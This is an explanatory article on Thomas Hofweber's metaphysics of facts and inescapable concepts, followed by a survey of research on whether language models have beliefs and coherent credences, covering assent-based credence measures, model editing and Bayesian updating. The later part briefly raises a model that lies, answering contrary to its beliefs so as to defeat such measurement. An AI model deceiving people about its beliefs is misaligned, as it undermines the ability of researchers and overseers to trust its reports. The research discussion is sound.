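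Trueman makes a similar objection without appealing to aliens. A thousand years ago no language could express quantum mechanics, because none had words for concepts such as superposition. Presumably present-day English can't express some of the physics of the thirty-first century either. Yet Hofweber accepts that present-day English can express every fact, given his allowance for words like "this". Trueman responds that the future physicists have concepts we lack, and that new names for objects won't supply those concepts. Hofweber can't let "this" stand for a new property either, because he denies that there are properties in the external sense.

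Hofweber must say that if we can't translate the physicists' sentences into present-day English, those sentences mean nothing. But the physicists might draw conclusions from them and refuse to assert them until they had the right evidence, as people do with meaningful sentences. Trueman's example is therefore a good reason to doubt the internal reading of "every fact", and without that reading the argument against ineffable facts fails. The example doesn't provide a fact beyond human minds, though, since the physicists are human and we could presumably learn their theory.

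### Why the argument needs inescapable concepts

Even if the argument succeeds, "fact" might be a poor concept to use in metaphysics. Hofweber (2022), in *Inescapable concepts*, illustrates the problem using the example of numbers. If numbers don't exist, there could still be number-like things, such as the sets that mathematicians often use in their place, and perhaps we should have asked about those. He calls an answer *shallow* if it only settles the question as someone happened to put it, and *deep* if it settles a question and no similar question would have been better to ask.

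A critic could accept Hofweber's use of the word "fact" but propose that we ask about facts\* instead, where this new concept covers whatever the aliens understand. Hofweber replies that some concepts are inescapable, meaning that we can't rationally, by our own standards, replace them with others for the purposes of inquiry. Drugs or hypnosis might still remove any concept from our minds, and a large enough bribe might make it worthwhile to give one up, but neither would show that the replacement captured reality better.

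His simplest example is the concept *ought*. Suppose someone offers you a new concept, ought\*, and what you ought\* to do sometimes differs from what you ought to do. If you switched to it, you would sometimes do what you ought not to do, even if you reasoned perfectly. You can see this in advance, so you ought not to switch, whatever the details of the new concept.

The case for *fact* is similar. It is true that p exactly when it is a fact that p, and inquiry aims at the truth. To replace facts with facts\*, we would also need to replace truth with truth\*, and then inquiry with inquiry\*, an activity with a different aim. Hofweber argues that people seeking the truth can't rationally decide to do this, because they can see that it would lead them away from the truth.

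Eklund (2023), in *Possible Limits of Conceptual Engineering*, treats inescapability as one possible limit on the project of improving our concepts. He also discusses what David Chalmers calls bedrock expressions, which we can't replace in certain disputes without losing what the dispute was about. Eklund points out that this might be a loss we can and should live with. One could give the same response about "fact", but it works less well there, because for an inquirer the truth isn't just one benefit among others.

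### Immanent metaphysics and its critics

Different thinkers can have different inescapable concepts. Classical logicians infer "p" from "not not p", while intuitionist logicians reject this inference. The classical logician can prove, by classical rules, that the inference never leads from truth to falsehood, and so has a reason never to give it up. But Hofweber thinks it would be equally irrational for the intuitionist to switch to classical logic. Similarly, fact\* might be inescapable for the aliens. This suggests that if a concept is inescapable for us, we can conclude only that we can't rationally give it up, and nothing about the world.

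Hofweber's answer is what he calls the immanent stance. We set the goal of an inquiry when we ask a question, and we have to ask it in the concepts we have. The world determines which answer is correct, but it doesn't require anyone to describe it in particular terms. We are entitled to the concepts we start with until we find something wrong with them, and the existence of alternatives isn't itself a reason to think something is wrong. So when we ask whether *fact* or *fact\** is better for finding out what reality is like, the answer is *fact*. *Fact\** is better for inquiry\*, which isn't what we asked about.

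Immanent metaphysics is the attempt to learn about reality by working out what follows from our concepts and showing that those concepts are inescapable. Hofweber calls it neo-Kantian. Kant thought that certain concepts, the categories, apply to everything we can experience, and that we can learn by reflecting on them, for example, that every change has a cause. He argued that experience would be impossible without the categories. Hofweber can't argue like this, because he allows that other thinkers may do without the concepts that are inescapable for us. He also drops Kant's division between the world as it appears to us and the world as it is in itself, so he intends his conclusions to hold of reality without qualification.

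Hofweber accepts that the aliens could defend fact\* in exactly the same way. Whether that matters depends on whether one agrees that our own questions set the target. He says Eklund and Ted Sider think that reality sets it before anyone asks, and he calls his own view debatable. For anyone who agrees with them, the argument from inescapability shows only which concepts we must keep using.

David Gordon, in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, called *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* "arresting". Eklund (2025), in his review of the book, described the discussion as "original, interesting, and exciting" and noted that much of the book defends the legitimacy of its overall strategy.

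Richardson (2025), in *Neo-Hegelian Idealism*, attacks that strategy. He argues that supposedly inescapable concepts, such as truth and fact, are more plausibly products of history, and so neither timeless nor inescapable. He proposes instead that certain *functions* are inescapable, and that different concepts fulfil them in different periods. Hofweber doesn't need his concepts to be timeless, since he already allows that other thinkers have different ones. But it would count against him if people had replaced their concept of a fact for reasons that were good by their own standards.

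## Do language models have beliefs, and can they be rational?

Hofweber and his computer science colleagues took up this question in their two joint papers of June 2024. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, which they revised in November 2025, they argue that norms of rationality apply to some language models and not to others. The other paper, *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. The rationality paper seems to have remained a preprint, since ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, listed only the editing paper under Hofweber's name in July 2026. The rationality paper cites neither of Hofweber's books.

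### Arational or irrational?

People sometimes call an AI system rational just because it does its job well. Hofweber and colleagues use the word in a more demanding sense, in which we evaluate the beliefs and other inner states that produce the behaviour. A system could behave intelligently and still not be rational in this sense if its success didn't come from representing the world.

Something can also fail to be rational in two ways. A toaster is *arational* because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is *irrational* because the norms do apply and this person violates a coherence norm, a requirement on how beliefs fit together.

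Such norms can apply to a language model only if it has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think one argument for such beliefs is too simple. The argument is that models can tell us the capital of France, so they know what it is, and whoever knows something also believes it. But we can also learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, and neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

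### Why predicting text isn't believing

The best-known objection to the idea that language models have beliefs is that their inner states don't represent anything. Hofweber and colleagues grant that these states represent the world, but worry that representing something isn't enough for believing it. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, but not for imagination. If I imagine that I am the head chef at a French restaurant, my imagining isn't defective just because it is false, whereas a false belief that I am the chef would be defective even if it gave me more confidence in the kitchen.

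The inner states of a pre-trained model have a different standard, which is whether they help predict the next token. A model may well build up a picture of the world to predict text, but a simple, inaccurate picture could work better than a true one, and then its inaccuracy would not be a fault. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models generally have no beliefs and are arational.

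Fine-tuning can change this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to get higher ratings. If the raters reward truthful answers, the training favours inner states that contribute to truthfulness. Truth then becomes part of what those states are for, and they can be beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text chosen because it is true, might also work. Text that merely happens to be true wouldn't be enough, because the argument is about what the states are supposed to do.

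Hofweber and colleagues see a difficulty in that raters reward what they *believe* to be true. Raters also reward answers for being helpful or elegant, so one could say that approval is the standard for the model's states. A defender might reply that evolution rewarded our ancestors for surviving, not for being right, and we have beliefs anyway. But if such an indirect connection to truth is enough, pre-training might be enough too, since a true picture of the world often helps in predicting what people write. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what gives a state truth as its standard, and their distinction between the two kinds of model depends on the answer.

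If they are right, the norm of logical coherence follows. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so a model that aims at the truth shouldn't hold both. A pre-trained model has no such reason to be coherent. It learns from text in which people contradict each other, whereas humans learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

### How strongly does a model believe something?

Beliefs also come in degrees. Someone's credence in a proposition is how strongly they believe it, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Credences have coherence norms too. For example, your credences in rain and in no rain should add up to 1. It isn't obvious how to apply these norms to a language model, which assigns probabilities to tokens rather than propositions.

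Hofweber and colleagues propose to connect the two with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection (MAC). The basic idea is to ask "Is it the case that p?" and see how probable the model makes the answer "yes". This number is too low as it stands, because the model could also agree with "yeah" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting and call the sum as(p). The result is still too low, since some of the probability goes to evasive answers about what an AI can't discuss. They therefore also add up the ways of dissenting, ds(p), and take the ratio:

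cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent and 0.2 to everything else. Its credence in p is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. They suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be enough in practice, and call this the Yes-No approximation.

They don't count answers like "I am certain that p" toward a model's credence in p, so that they can test whether its expressions of certainty match its credence. They also don't require assent to not-p to be as probable as dissent from p. They measure a model's credences in p and not-p with two separate questions, and the two may add up to more or less than 1. If they had to add up to 1, models would be coherent in this way by definition.

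The authors point out that the method measures what they call revealed belief, so it fails for a model that can lie, that is, answer contrary to what it believes. To catch such a model, we would need to identify its beliefs independently of the text it produces, and they don't know whether this is possible.

### The accuracy argument

Probabilism is the view that credences should obey the axioms of probability. Hofweber and colleagues support it with an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. If you aim at the truth, your credence should be close to 1 in what is true and close to 0 in what is false. The Brier score measures how far your credences are from the truth. It is the sum, over all the propositions, of the squared difference between your credence and the truth value (1 or 0), so a lower score is better.

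Take someone with a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p. These add up to 1.3, so they are incoherent. Now compare them with 0.55 and 0.45, which we get by subtracting 0.15 from each:

| Credences in p and not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

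The coherent pair is more accurate whether or not p is true, so we can see that 0.7 and 0.6 are a mistake without knowing anything about p. Joyce showed that for any credences that violate the axioms, there are others that obey them and are more accurate whatever the world is like. Coherent credences are never open to this criticism, but they can still be very inaccurate, for example if someone has credences of 0.01 in p and 0.99 in not-p, and p is true.

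The argument requires a thinker that aims at accuracy, whether or not it is human, so Hofweber and colleagues apply it to models fine-tuned for truthfulness and not to models that are only pre-trained.

### Are the probabilities of current models coherent?

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used a method very close to the Yes-No approximation on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model released in August 2026. They gave it 160 items, each with three possible labels, for example that a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked both whether it was the right one and whether it was *not* the right one. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1, but their sum differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. In 196 of the 480 pairs, "no" was the more probable answer to both questions.

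When Li and colleagues asked the same model to write down its probabilities as numbers, it missed by only 0.122, and the sums, which had tended to be too low, now tended to be too high. This is a problem for MAC because it uses token probabilities, and for Qwen this choice more than doubles the measured incoherence. In their paper on model editing, Hase and colleagues had already noted that a model can express 80 percent confidence in two ways. It can give an answer a probability of 0.8, or it can give a probability of nearly 1 to a sentence that contains the words "I am 80% sure". They didn't know in which of these ways fine-tuned models express their credences.

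Li and colleagues tested Qwen without letting it reason first, and other systems come closer to meeting this requirement. Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities instead of text, missed it by 0.064. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 met it almost perfectly.

Negation is only the simplest case. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, several of them from 2026, for probabilities about the next day's return on a stock. They calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee from each model. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.40 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 0.8167 to the combined range. A bettor who buys the two separate bets at these prices and sells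 the combined one makes 0.0334 whatever the stock does.

Incoherence was common, but its size varied about a hundredfold between models. The guaranteed profit per unit staked averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar then found that irrelevant details in the questions, such as a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent, could make GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent. When they asked about all 14 events together, the incoherence almost disappeared.

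Hofweber and colleagues would be cautious about calling the models irrational on this evidence, because a chatbot that contradicts itself may only be reproducing contradictions in its training text. That is plausible for disputed facts, but it is hard to see how contradictions on the internet would explain the effect of a phone battery. GPT-OSS-120B is also evidently able to answer coherently, since it does so when given the questions together. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence only as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to what it "really" believes.

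### Changing one fact

If the training text causes some contradictions, controlling that text helps, and the editing paper was partly meant to do this. The paper is also about belief revision, or how a rational thinker should change existing beliefs after learning something new. Model editing is the engineering version of this task.

Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with this, in three groups:

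- **Defining the task.** Suppose a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Are they both American, both Canadian, or from somewhere else? Nobody can say what the edited model ought to answer.
- **Building tests.** If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, this should affect how likely we think it is to be venomous. But even experts may disagree about how much.
- **Assuming that there are beliefs to edit.** A model that has learned from millions of authors may simulate different people in different contexts, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes.

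Their experiment avoids the first two groups by using an artificial world in which the right answers are known. They took people, places and other entities from the database Wikidata and generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about them. Some facts in the corpus make others more likely. For example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation. They trained a model with 83 million parameters from scratch on this corpus, and it learned more than 90 percent of the 100,000 basic facts.

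For comparison, they built an ideal Bayesian reasoner that counts how often each claim occurs in the corpus. To find the probability that Arthur Green is an architect, it multiplies the probability that he attended each school by the share of architects among that school's students, then adds the results. An edit such as "Arthur Green went to a different school" counts as many new observations, so it also changes the probabilities the reasoner assigns to his possible occupations.

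The language model almost never updated related answers after an edit. When an edit should have changed a related answer, the model always gave the new answer to the edited question (an accuracy of 1.00), but its accuracy on the related question fell from 0.97 to 0.01. Its answers about other people stayed almost the same. In one example, the edit changed a writer's school, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new school but didn't infer the new occupation. It didn't even accept the sentence that adds "is true" to the new fact.

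The experiment shows that this way of editing a model doesn't do what belief revision should do, but it doesn't show that the model is irrational. The researchers had trained it only to predict text, some of it deliberately false, so by the standards of the rationality paper it has no beliefs and is arational. The experiment dates from 2024 and used a very small model. The researchers say that a larger one, with some grasp of basic logic, might do better.

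Small models can do better with a different procedure. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained models on an artificial language that could only express how things are ordered. The models' credences were inconsistent at first, even though the training texts were consistent. One possible reason they mention is that combining many consistent opinions can produce an inconsistent whole, as happens in voting paradoxes. If so, clean training text won't isolate failures of rationality as neatly as Hofweber and colleagues hope. But the models became more coherent when they continued to train on texts they had generated, and they could then update their other credences in light of a new fact.

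Editing is also less reliable than earlier work suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that edits succeeded only 38.5 percent of the time under realistic conditions, compared with the 96.8 percent reported earlier. The main reason for the difference was that the earlier tests had revealed the content and length of the correct answer.

### Learning from what the user says

A Bayesian thinker should change its credences in response to evidence. Hofweber and colleagues hold that this norm doesn't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive anything. An edit to the model isn't evidence, since it changes the model from outside. They still think coherence norms apply to the edited model, provided it aims at the truth.

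This seems too quick. They count what humans learn from other people as evidence, and a chatbot also receives information from its users and documents. One can at least test whether it responds to this information as Bayes' theorem requires, and several groups have.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as "My favourite author is", followed by either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after some evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. They added evidence such as "I prefer reading social observers" and compared the shift in the model's odds between the two endings with the shift the theorem requires, on a logarithmic scale. Larger models followed the theorem more closely, with a correlation of 0.906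 between coherence and the logarithm of model size. But the odds shifted too little in every model, and even in the largest, with about 14 billion parameters, they shifted only about half as far as the theorem requires.

These were all pre-trained models, which on Hofweber's view aren't subject to norms of coherence. They still become more coherent with size. This doesn't refute him, since his claim is about which norms apply, but it does suggest that fine-tuning isn't the only source of coherence. A passage is usually written by one author who makes sense, so a model may become more coherent as it gets better at predicting passages.

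Irrelevant evidence has changed chatbots' confidence when it should have made no difference. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found in *From Evidence to Belief* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o became more confident when given good evidence, as they should. But when the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a passage that belonged to a different science question, its average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

Something similar happens with full beliefs. The classical theory of belief revision, AGM (named after its three creators' initials), requires a thinker to accept new information while giving up as little as possible. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on 2,400 artificial scenarios. The models usually accepted the new information and remained consistent, but they also gave up unrelated beliefs. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini, did better with a single revision but got worse faster over a series of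 revisions. These models, which read the new information in their prompts, therefore changed too much, whereas the edited model of 2024 changed too little. Both o3-mini and the models that Kim and colleagues used are now well behind the best systems, whose errors may differ in size.

### Is a "yes" an assertion?

A philosopher could accept all these measurements and still deny that they measure belief. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey in *Philosophy Compass*, lists belief-like attitudes, representation and reasoning among the topics that still divide philosophers, and traces the disputes to older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Hofweber and colleagues assume that models represent the world, which is one of the disputed points, and anyone who rejects this assumption can reject the rest of their argument.

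MAC also relies on a connection between saying "yes" and believing. For humans, the connection is so close that it sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true (Moore's paradox). In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models and found that they largely recognise such sentences as odd, and accept them more readily when the speaker is only reading aloud. But the models' judgements about what a speaker must believe didn't match their choices of what a speaker would say. In their written reasoning, they often recalled the paradox by name and applied a rule about it. The models seem to have learned a fact about certain sentences without working out what an assertion requires of the person who makes it.

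This doesn't show whether the models have beliefs of their own, since the speaker in the tests was a fictional character called Robin. Philosophers also disagree about whether a language model can assert anything. If it can't, its "yes" is not assent in the ordinary sense, and using the ratio of "yes" to "no" to measure belief needs some other justification.

One possible justification is that the number helps to explain what the model does. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) applies this idea to diagnosis problems, where the best decision depends on how likely each condition is and how bad each mistake would be. It compares the probabilities a model reports with the actions it chooses, and sets out conditions under which the reported probabilities can't be the beliefs behind those actions. Such a test could also help with the problem of lying, because it doesn't assume that the model's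 answers are sincere.
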